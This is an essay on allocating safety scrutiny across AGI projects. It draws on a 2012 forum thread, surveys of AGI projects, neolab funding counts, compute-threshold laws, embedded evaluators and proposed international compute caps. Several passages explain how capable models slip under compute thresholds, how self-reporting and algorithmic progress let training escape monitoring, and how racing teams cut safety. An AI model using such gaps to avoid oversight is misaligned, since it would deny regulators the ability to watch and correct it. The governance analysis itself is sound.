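# How to divide safety scrutiny among many AGI projects that will probably fail

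## The many projects that aim at AGI, and the question they raise

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and act across a wide range of domains at or above human level. Dozens of organisations are trying to build it, from companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars to university groups with a handful of staff, as are an unknown number of people working alone. Almost all of them will probably fail. But many researchers think that a project that succeeded without taking care could do enormous harm, up to human extinction, so regulators, evaluators, auditors and other researchers have reason to examine these projects. They cannot examine all of them closely, so they must decide whether to focus on the projects most likely to succeed, the ones that would be most dangerous if they succeeded, or others.

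### One programmer in 2012

People were arguing about this well before the current boom. In May 2012, a commenter called FinalState on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, said he was in the last stages of building a working AGI, apparently on his own. Someone asked other readers what probability they would give that his claim was true.

One reader answered 0% for the present, since FinalState had not finished, and 2% for the coming year, which came from a textbook rule for turning a run of past failures into a probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thought 2% was too high by "maybe five orders of magnitude", which would make it about two in ten million. He wrote that he would have given odds like 2% to EURISKO destroying the world, back when its author, Douglas Lenat, was the first person ever to try to build something self-improving. But many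 strangers on the internet claim to have AGI, and Yudkowsky expected homebrew projects to end the world in only a tiny fraction of possible futures. The reader then went back to the post, saw that no university or other institution backed the work, and lowered the estimate by two or three orders of magnitude.

Another participant accepted a figure of about 10^-7, or one in ten million, for an internet user known only to want to build AGI and to be willing to put real effort into it. For a person picked at random from everyone online, the same participant set a ceiling of about 10^-10 over the next decade and admitted having no idea what the lower bound was. The factor of a thousand between the two figures depended on how one read "random person", and at least one reader had to read the comment three times to understand why they differed.

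Commenters also disputed whether FinalState was serious. One said he had admitted to being a troll, and another found the supposed admission ambiguous. A third put the chance that he was serious somewhere above 40%, but pointed out that this hardly mattered, because learning for certain that he was sincere would only about double his chance of success, a tiny change compared with a disagreement of five orders of magnitude.

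Commenters then discussed what to do about him. Some of the forum's readers worked for or supported the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit whose mission was to prevent dangerous AGI, and they could presumably have made his life difficult. One commenter argued that they should leave him alone because suppressing such an implausible attempt would be far out of proportion to the risk. The commenter compared his post to a Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which someone extracts concessions by threatening a vast but very unlikely loss. Someone who replied mostly agreed but added that it depends on how much suppression one has in mind. That seems right, because emailing a hobbyist three questions takes almost no effort and has few of the drawbacks of harassing him.

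Another commenter in the thread cared about people like FinalState for a different reason. The commenter thought they were informative about human beings because, despite their negligible chances, they believe they are about to create AGI and still take no serious precautions. Other participants doubted the inference because people who announce a homemade AGI are hardly a representative sample, and their carelessness may have little to do with that of someone whose chances are orders of magnitude better.

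### Odds, harm and their product

The thread already contains most of the ideas needed for this problem but doesn't give them fixed names. A *long shot* is a project that aims at AGI but is very unlikely to achieve it. *Scrutiny* is the limited attention that regulators, evaluators, auditors and researchers can give to a project's safety. A project's *success odds*, p, are the probability that it builds AGI within a stated period. Its *conditional harm*, h, is the harm expected if it succeeds. Its *expected harm* is p × h.

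Suppose a large laboratory with a serious safety team has a 5% chance of building AGI in the period, and its AGI would do 100 units of harm on average. Its expected harm is 0.05 × 100 = 5. Suppose a hobbyist has no safety measures, and his AGI would do 1,000 units. If his chance of success is 2%, the first figure from the 2012 thread, his expected harm is 20, four times the laboratory's. If it is two in ten million, Yudkowsky's figure, his expected harm is 0.0002, and the laboratory's is 25,000 times larger. Only the estimate of his chances differs between the two cases, and changing it reverses which project has the higher expected harm.

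The formula p × h also covers only the case where a project succeeds in building AGI, a gap that one of the 2012 commenters noticed in passing. A project can fail to build AGI and still produce something that works, such as an algorithm that beats the best existing ones at a narrow task. The formula leaves out any harm or good from such by-products.

### The counts of 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, made the first attempt at a full count of AGI projects with policy in mind. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 active projects, most of which belonged to universities or companies. Academic projects tended to describe their aim as advancing knowledge, while corporate projects tended to describe theirs as benefiting humanity and were more likely to do something about safety. All of the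 larger projects were in the United States or in countries allied with it.

Three years later the institute repeated the survey with a broader search, and Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 72 projects in 37 countries. For this desk research, done between June and September 2020, they read project websites, press articles, conference proceedings and the field's own journal, searched the web, the startup database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. They counted a project as active if it had shown any activity in the previous three years, even without progress, so the list includes one that had publicly disbanded in 2019. They left out groups working on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading systems, unless a group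 explicitly said it was trying to build AGI, because there were too many others to review one by one.

The increase from 45 projects to 72 came mostly from a better search, not from growth. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied that search to the earlier period, they found that 70 projects had been active in 2017, which means the first survey had missed more than a third of them. By 2020, 13 of the 70, nearly one in five, had stopped and 15 new ones had started, so the total had barely changed. The second survey surely missed some projects too, since it relied on public information, mainly in English, and would not have found a programmer who worked without telling anyone. Fitzgerald and colleagues call 72 a lower bound.

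The biggest projects had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. The smallest size class had about five full-time people or fewer, and the largest had about fifty or more. Most projects were small to medium-sized. The four largest were DeepMind in London, which belonged to Google; OpenAI in San Francisco; and two brain-simulation efforts in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, both of which have since closed. The smallest included one-person efforts on GitHub, similar to what FinalState had described. The projects also included Cyc, which Lenat founded in 1984 after EURISKO.

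Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted the projects by whether they had dedicated safety work, acknowledged the issue without working on it, dismissed it, or had published nothing about it. Most had no dedicated safety work, and some openly dismissed the issue. The projects that published nothing are hard to interpret. A three-person company may have no safety policy because it is reckless, or because it has built nothing that could hurt anybody. One group of companies combined humanitarian goals with attention to safety, which was largely missing from the academic projects and a cluster of mostly small private companies. If lack of safety work is any guide to conditional harm, many of the projects with the lowest p may have had the highest h, and ranking projects by p would give a very different order from ranking them by h.

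The survey suggests that policymaking may benefit from a focus on the larger projects, because the gap between the largest and smallest was so wide. It also warns that size may be an imperfect or even misleading proxy for capability. Headcount was observable, but the factors that decide whether a project succeeds (talent, money, computing power, management, and whether the technical approach can work at all) were mostly private or in dispute.

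The number of projects also mattered to them in itself. They cite a 2016 game-theoretic model by Stuart Armstrong and co-authors in which several teams race to build AGI. The risk of catastrophe rises with the number of teams, and it rises further if the teams are closely matched, because a team then gains more by skimping on safety. This complicates the simple product, since a project can raise the expected harm from its rivals even if it never succeeds itself. A well-funded newcomer might have this effect, though a hobbyist presumably would not.

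In addition to the 72 projects, the survey separately lists many that claimed to focus on AGI but showed little other activity on it. These are awkward for anyone allocating scrutiny, because it takes some scrutiny to tell an empty claim from a quiet project.

These data are out of date. They end in September 2020, before the release of ChatGPT and the founding of Anthropic, which is now one of the two or three strongest developers.

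### The neolabs

The newer projects are mostly *neolabs*, research-first AI companies, usually founded since 2024, that raise money before they have a product or revenue. Investors, rather than risk researchers, have been counting them. *The rise of the neolab*, by the venture firm Radical Ventures, traces the wave to June 2024, when OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence. The company raised $1 billion within four months and reached a valuation of $32 billion in under a year, without a public roadmap.

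Counts of neolabs vary widely. The largest is from Leonis Capital, another venture firm. Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese version of the firm's report that appeared in September, gives it as 119 companies and $94.3 billion invested since 2024. Radical Ventures counts a little over 40 companies and $40 billion. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) repeats a narrower figure of 29 companies founded since June 2024, with $23 billion between them. Much of the difference must come from how each source defines a neolab.

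Many neolabs do not aim at AGI. Leonis divides its 119 by how expensive their research is to test and how fast it could earn money. Sixty companies are in the slow and expensive group, which holds 60% of the capital. That group includes superintelligence companies with no product and companies working on AI that improves itself, but also makers of humanoid robots and firms looking for new drugs and materials. Another 24 sell access to large models, write code or build autonomous systems for defence. A further 26 work on products such as small models that run on a phone, or generated video and sound, and the last nine are mostly in science and safety research. So at most 119 of these companies aim at AGI, and probably far fewer. Radical Ventures estimates that neolabs pursuing general intelligence have $15 billion behind them, against nearly $400 billion for the established frontier labs.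 Both firms earn their money from this market, and Radical has stakes in several of the companies it describes, though it is hard to see why that would lead it to understate the total.

The companies that do want general intelligence are betting on different routes to it. Some think that models trained on text will reach a limit and that the next step is a model that predicts how a physical environment will change. Others want models that propose and build in their own improvements, keep learning after release, or learn by trial and error in simulators instead of from human writing. The investor Radical Ventures writes that "most NeoLabs will not reach the frontier," but that a single one that does might pay for the whole portfolio. An investor can therefore be happy with forty failures and one success, but a regulator looking at the same forty-one companies has to worry about which one will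 succeed. A failed company's work may also continue elsewhere. In Radical's middle scenario, a larger company absorbs the staff and technology.

New projects keep appearing. Huxiu's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026) lists nine AI companies that by early September had passed a valuation of $1 billion within six months of their founding, nearly all with no product and no revenue. Dina's *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (2026) reports that two Stanford professors launched Noeri in November with $110 million. Discovery Loop, led by the former Google researcher Jeff Dean, launched in August and closed a seed round of $1.2 billion in early December. EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports that its 43-person founding team has already run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops. Its stated purpose is to develop AI for hard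 problems in machine learning, science and engineering, which counts as aiming at AGI only on some interpretations.

Headcount, the old measure of size, works poorly for these companies. By that measure alone, Discovery Loop would have fallen short of the top class in the 2020 survey. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company researching how to train large models with less data, has a couple of dozen people and nothing to sell, according to Rojas. It would have ranked as medium, but investors value it at $6 billion. Revenue is no better a guide, since only 16 of the 119 companies in the Sina Tech version of the Leonis report disclose any. Valuations are available for most of them, but they partly reflect how eager other investors are. The report also notes that neolabs have nothing like the clinical trials that let outsiders follow a biotech company's progress.

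The investors' counts also leave out people like FinalState. They list only companies that have raised money, so they miss anyone working at home on an idea, good or bad. Nobody knows how many such people there are.

### Five answers

There are five main answers to where scrutiny should go. The most common is to watch the few projects most likely to succeed, because a project that never builds AGI never does the harm AGI would do. Another is to watch the projects that would do the most harm if they worked, even if they probably won't. A third is to allocate scrutiny by *marginal effect*, the amount of expected harm that one more unit of scrutiny would remove from a project, which may be small for a company that many people already watch. A fourth, close to what the commenter who wanted to leave FinalState alone had in mind, is that some chances are too small to deserve any attention. The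 fifth is to give every project a check light enough to be practical for all of them, and to examine more closely only those where something turns up.

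## The case for watching the likeliest to succeed

The simplest argument for watching the projects most likely to succeed is that each hour of scrutiny covers more of the probability of AGI. Suppose two leading companies each have a 20% chance of building AGI in some period, and forty long shots each have a 0.1% chance. Examining a leader takes 1,000 hours, because it has many models and thousands of staff, while examining a long shot takes 100. The two leaders together take 2,000 hours and account for 40 percentage points of probability, or 0.02 points per hour. The forty long shots take 4,000 hours and account for 4 points, or 0.001 points per hour, which is one-twentieth as much.

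Careless small projects may have higher conditional harm than the leaders, but in this example it would have to be more than twenty times higher to reverse the ranking, and that may not be possible. If a leader's AGI would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, a reckless project's AGI can be at most ten times as bad, since its chance can't exceed 100%. The ratio between two projects' odds of success has no such limit. In the 2012 thread, estimates for one programmer differed by five orders of magnitude. Differences in odds can therefore easily outweigh differences in harm, unless the leaders are already very safe. Someone who puts a leader's chance of catastrophe at 0.1% rather than 10% has much more reason to scrutinize other projects.

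Leaders are also easy to find. They sell products, publish results and have offices, whereas a regulator could spend months establishing which small projects exist. The 2020 survey leaned towards the larger projects for similar reasons. Funding is even more unevenly divided than staffing was then. By Radical Ventures' estimate, the established frontier labs have about 27 times as much funding as all the neolabs pursuing general intelligence combined. Observers can still misjudge who leads, but they are unlikely to overlook a company with billions of dollars of computing equipment.

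### How leaders give warning

Watching the leaders may also help against projects that nobody watches. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper over time, because chips do more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations. They call the combination compute efficiency. As it rises, more organisations can afford any given capability (the access effect), and each organisation gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The biggest spenders benefit from the performance effect too, so they tend to reach each new capability first, and everyone else follows as the price falls.

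Suppose the first model able to break into most office networks costs $1 billion to train, and the cost of matching it falls threefold every year. A company with $100 million to spend gets there after about 2.1 years, a group with $10 million after 4.2 years, and someone with $1 million after 6.3. By the time the $100 million company arrives, a leader still spending $1 billion gets ten times as much for its money as it did at the start. In general,

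delay in years = ln(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost).

Faster progress shortens the delay. If the cost falls sixfold a year, the $100 million company is only about 1.3 years behind.

The delay gives other people time to act. Evaluators who find the capability in the leader's model can warn software makers and governments about it, so they can prepare before a less careful project has it. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore want large developers to test their models for emerging risks and share what they learn. They expect the most dangerous capabilities to become widely available eventually, so they also want governments to build defences and perhaps to slow the spread of those capabilities.

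This argument holds only if all the projects draw on roughly the same stock of algorithms. A neolab betting on a different technique might find something the leaders don't have, and the new capability would then appear there first. The argument is also stronger for the steps on the way to AGI than for AGI itself. If the leader's system causes the catastrophe, its arrival isn't a warning for anybody, though that is hardly a reason to watch the leader less.

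### Writing the leaders into law

A legislator who wants to regulate only the leaders has to define them, usually with a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity, such as the number of operations used to train a model, with a set value, such as 10^26. Anyone above that value gets more scrutiny. Bank supervisors use the same kind of rule when they watch American banks with $250 billion or more in assets more closely than the rest.

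The quantity can describe the developer (staff or revenue), the resources used to build the model (operations or dollars), what the model can do (test results) or its impact (number of users). So far legislators have mostly chosen training computation. A developer can estimate it before training starts, there are fairly standard ways to measure it, and data-centre operators could in principle check the figure. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and impact can be measured only once people use it.

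The European Union's AI Act sets its line at 10^25 operations and presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The line is only a default, and Bommasani and colleagues explain that the Commission can also consider a model's size, its test results and its reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models that don't meet the numerical criteria.

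Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

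New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same two lines in its amended form but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since passed its own law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, groups all three states' laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Congress has three serious proposals before it and has passed none of them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated and to block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They would cover roughly the same developers but treat them differently:

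- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would cover anyone who wants to release an advanced model, and would require approval first.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has the lightest touch, with no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, whose duties depended on the developer's size. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said it focused only on "the handful of companies" at the front. Trahan's November revision, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself.
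- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them even internally. It would also let the government limit how fast a frontier developer's capabilities grow.

A hobbyist would presumably fall outside all three. A neolab working on self-improving AI is harder to place. It might have nothing to release and no model that counts as advanced, but still be doing the kind of research that worries the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act.

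### Assessors inside two companies

Voluntary scrutiny is going to the same companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. The evaluators are to verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of the company's AI research that AI performs. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, which works inside both companies, and with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

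The arrangement gives outsiders information they couldn't get from a released model, but the public sees only some of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that this evidence was redacted. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

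That is a respectable reason under the diffusion argument, because a detailed account of how a leader got ahead would help its followers catch up and so reduce the warning that the leader provides. But withholding the details leaves everyone else to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. It also may not be possible to separate a company's commercial secrets from information that would speed up dangerous rivals, since both describe what works.

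The White House is encouraging this concentration. In *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that top AI executives signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety with President Trump on 29 September. Frontier developers have until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, a deadline that Hashim and colleagues attribute to a White House body called the SI Force. Few people have experience of this work, so the frontier developers' rush to hire them will probably leave fewer for other projects.

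### Capable models below the line

All this depends on the thresholds covering the leading projects, and the 10^26-operation threshold misses much of what one of them has built. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These include some that advanced the frontier, and many took considerably fewer.

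Omitting the later stages of training can't explain the figure. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes them. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" still allows the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic has trained even one, it is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. But the duty to publish a report on release applies only to frontier models, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations doesn't trigger it, however capable it is.

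On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models if used on its own, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said reliance on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, out of regulatory scope. He also said outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing Anthropic used. This is a problem for a rule whose main advantage was supposed to be that people could measure computing. AI companies usually keep their training figures secret, so in practice a regulator relies on developers to report that they have crossed the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues warn about this. An earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide whether it applied to them, and many decided that it didn't.

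Algorithmic progress makes the problem worse every year. If the computing needed for a given performance falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with 10^25 in about 2.1 years. If it falls to a sixth each year, that takes about 1.3 years. The diffusion argument relies on this decline to explain why leaders come first and others follow, but the decline also means that a fixed number of operations corresponds to a model that is less and less advanced for its time.

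A revenue threshold has a different flaw, because it can miss well-funded companies that sell nothing. A company like Safe Superintelligence could train a model with more than 10^26 operations and still not count as a large frontier developer in California. It would have to report on any models it released, but not publish a plan for catastrophic risks. It is reasonable to spare small firms paperwork they can't afford, but a neolab with a billion dollars is small only in having no customers. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general measures of company size for this reason, and cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. They add that even OpenAI and Anthropic could look fairly small by head count.

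### Other ways to draw the line

The simplest fix is to lower the compute threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for models from large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect his own company more than most others, because he thinks it trains models more efficiently.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports the investor David Sacks's complaint that a bill drafted by Anthropic, with a line at 10^25, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". McCandlish and Sacks could both be right, because ordinary startups will cross any fixed line as computing gets cheaper, and some dangerous models will stay under it as algorithms improve. Limiting the rule to large developers answers part of Sacks's complaint but brings back the question of how to measure size.

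*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposes regulating the company instead of the individual model, with a trigger such as its yearly spending on AI research and development. A spending trigger suits the neolabs much better than a revenue trigger, because they spend nearly all their money on research. It also avoids arguments about which training run counts towards which model. And it meets most of the California report's objection to company-wide measures, because a supermarket chain trying out AI wouldn't count as a frontier developer just for being big.

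Suppose the threshold for scrutiny were $1 billion in spending a year. The established laboratories would be far above it, but Discovery Loop would cross it only by spending nearly all of its $1.2 billion seed round in a year. A $200 million threshold would soon cover Discovery Loop, along with a number of companies that have no interest in AGI. Someone who wants to watch only the projects most likely to succeed may be happy with the higher threshold. But a spending threshold has the same weakness as a computing threshold, because a company that finds a cheaper method can make more progress while spending less. Companies also usually keep their spending private, so the regulator would need a right to see their accounts.

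Testing what models can do serves the purpose of the rules more directly than counting the operations used to train them. If legislators fear cyberattacks, they can check whether a model finds software vulnerabilities. Bommasani and colleagues think such tests are promising but see practical problems, since people don't yet agree on which tests to trust, and nobody can test a model before it exists. They suggest that measuring computing may work best as a cheap first filter for finding developers who might need a closer look. That is sensible, but given Kaplan's figures, the threshold would have to be low enough that many harmless models would be tested too.

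Another possible yardstick is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss and stop at each one until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Kaplan welcomed the exchange of data and published Anthropic's loss curve, but he warned that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stay within the limit and still make a much more capable model by doing more reinforcement learning.

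Regular updates would help whichever measure legislators choose. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027. But a yearly review is slow. If the computing needed falls by two-thirds each year, a threshold that was right in January is three times too high by the next January. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to be able to replace the measure as well as the number, which seems wise because the measure most policymakers chose has held up badly.

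### How much warning there is

How much early warning the leaders provide depends on how far behind the others are. The best data are about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between each major open-weight model's release and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on a common index. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

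On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, 29 days before that comparison, so the warning time was 64 days. Someone who first saw the capability in Anthropic's released model had about nine weeks to prepare before anyone in the world could download an equally good model.

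Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a longer lag of about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. The trends may well not hold that long, but a shrinking lag is bad news for anyone relying on it.

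These lags are far shorter than the years in the worked example, for two reasons. The companies behind the best open-weight models have large budgets, so they were never ten or a hundred times poorer than the leaders. And once they publish the weights, the group with $1 million doesn't have to wait 6.3 years to train its own model, because it can download one and build on it. A downloaded model isn't AGI, but it can write code and run experiments, which makes it useful to a long-shot project. If the leading companies keep a model's weights private, that model might stay out of such a project's reach for much longer.

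backslashN sees a related danger in Kaplan's figures. Some plans for international control assume that governments can monitor every computing cluster big enough to train a dangerous model, which would make it safe to publish new algorithms. If frontier models need fewer than 10^26 operations, clusters that nobody monitors may soon be big enough, or may be already.

Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so an insider could get more warning. This is a good argument for embedded assessors, who can see a model months before its release. But their warning has to reach the people who can use it, and the redactions at Anthropic suggest that some of the most useful evidence won't reach them.

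The nine-week lag at Kimi's release is long enough to fix some software, test a defence or brief a minister, but far too short to write a law. The RAISE Act will take effect more than a year after Hochul signed it. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. A halting order could stop a company from releasing its next model, but it couldn't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

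## The case for watching whatever would do most harm if it worked

Concentrating scrutiny on the leading projects leaves some chance that a small one will build AGI with nobody watching. People who think a carelessly built AGI could kill everyone worry about even a tiny chance of this, because nobody could undo the result. They would examine any project whose success could be catastrophic, however unlikely it is to succeed. They can also argue that the odds of success are mostly guesswork, whereas an outsider can at least ask whether a project takes any precautions.

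### Hazard and risk

Chemicals regulators have argued over a similar choice since the early 1970s. Löfstedt (2012), in *Risk vs. Hazard*, defines a hazard as the potential of a substance, activity or process to cause harm, and a risk as the likelihood of the harm combined with its severity. A *hazard-based rule* applies to anything that could do a given kind of damage, however unlikely that is, while a *risk-based rule* applies only when likelihood and severity together are high enough. For example, if a factory uses a cancer-causing solvent only in sealed pipes, a hazard-based rule still bans the solvent. Under a risk-based rule, the regulator estimates how much of it the workers breathe in and may let the factory keep using it.

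Companies can lose a product when regulators judge it by hazard rather than risk. According to *Comment on Risk versus Hazard* (2017), Löfstedt's 2011 article on European chemicals policy attributed the downfall of two major chemicals on the EU market to regulation by hazard. Another comment with the same title objected that his division into hazard-based and risk-based methods was incomplete and confusing. The objection seems fair, since a regulator has to know what a substance can do before estimating how often it will do it.

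A hazard-based rule for AGI is attractive because nobody has to settle whether FinalState's chance of success was 2% or two in ten million. But it suits a ban, which can cover a thousand projects without ranking them, better than an inspection schedule. An inspector with 1,000 hours has to rank projects, and hazard does little to help with that because nearly every project that aims at AGI could be catastrophic if it worked.

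### Bans and caps for everyone

The people who apply this idea to AGI mostly propose bans. Some of FinalState's readers supported the Singularity Institute, which was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft international agreement starts from the premise that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if "anyone, anywhere" builds superhuman AI with present methods. The full version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt development everywhere before anyone has an AGI that can automate AI research.

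The draft would ban training with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24. Training below 10^22 operations would need no approval, partly because MIRI did not want to regulate household computers. Owners would have to move any cluster bigger than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

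So a proposal that begins with "anyone, anywhere" would still ignore most hobbyists. Its limits on computing serve as a rough test of a project's odds of success, assuming that nobody can build superintelligence with a few chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this may not last, citing an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in about 4.2 years, and so escape monitoring. A December 2025 post from MIRI suggests that the rate may be as high as 60-fold a year for developers who are catching up, which would shorten the wait to about 1.1 years.

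Someone could also succeed with an approach other than deep learning that needs far less computing. For both reasons, the draft restricts research on better training methods, and the coalition could extend the restrictions to other approaches that seemed likely to produce superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think this could be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and inspectors could interview them. A programmer like FinalState would probably not be on the inspectors' list.

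Other proposals have a similar structure. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) also sets a cap of 10^24 operations, with an exception for a single international AGI project. Companies under the cap but above a lower danger threshold would have to show that their systems were safe, and developers below that threshold could carry on as before. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts treaty language for a moratorium, using principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

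*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes capping the computing used to train and run models. It also proposes making developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence strictly liable for harm, even if they were not negligent. Liability might deter a company with assets, but it would do little to deter a hobbyist who couldn't pay to rebuild one house, let alone compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

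Some people on LessWrong want small organisations, as well as large ones, to shut down voluntarily. They argue that nobody would work at a small one without believing it had a real chance of making progress towards powerful AI. If that belief is right, the organisation is raising everyone's chance of dying, and even a small increase is a reason to stop. FinalState's confidence shows that such beliefs are weak evidence. The argument is also about whether founders should close their own companies, which takes none of a regulator's time. A risk can therefore be large enough to justify closing a company but too small to justify inspecting it.

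*AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal's post for the research group AI Impacts, describes circumstances in which small projects would deserve much more attention. A very large number of people might become able to build unsafe AGI before anyone could build safe AGI. This could happen if unsafe AGI is much easier to build, individuals get much more computing power, and ideas keep spreading as they do in machine learning, where smaller teams soon reproduce large organisations' results with far fewer resources. Small projects would then have a real chance of succeeding. But the remedies Bergal suggests, secrecy and information security, apply mainly to the large organisations whose software other people would copy.

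### A race between careless teams

None of these proposals shows that a weak project's AGI would be worse than a strong one's. The best argument for that claim is that a team that is behind can catch up by skipping safety work, while a team that is well ahead has less to gain from skipping it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the race model that the 2020 survey cites, states this argument mathematically.

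In the model, n teams race to build AGI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds AGI first. The winner's AGI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AGI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AGI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting safety when µ is small.

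The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/µ. It also loses ε/n, because it might have won anyway and its AGI is now slightly less safe. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

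When each team knows only its own capability, x, similar reasoning gives a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1). When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up could win by setting its own just below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and losing would be worth s(1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to overtake.

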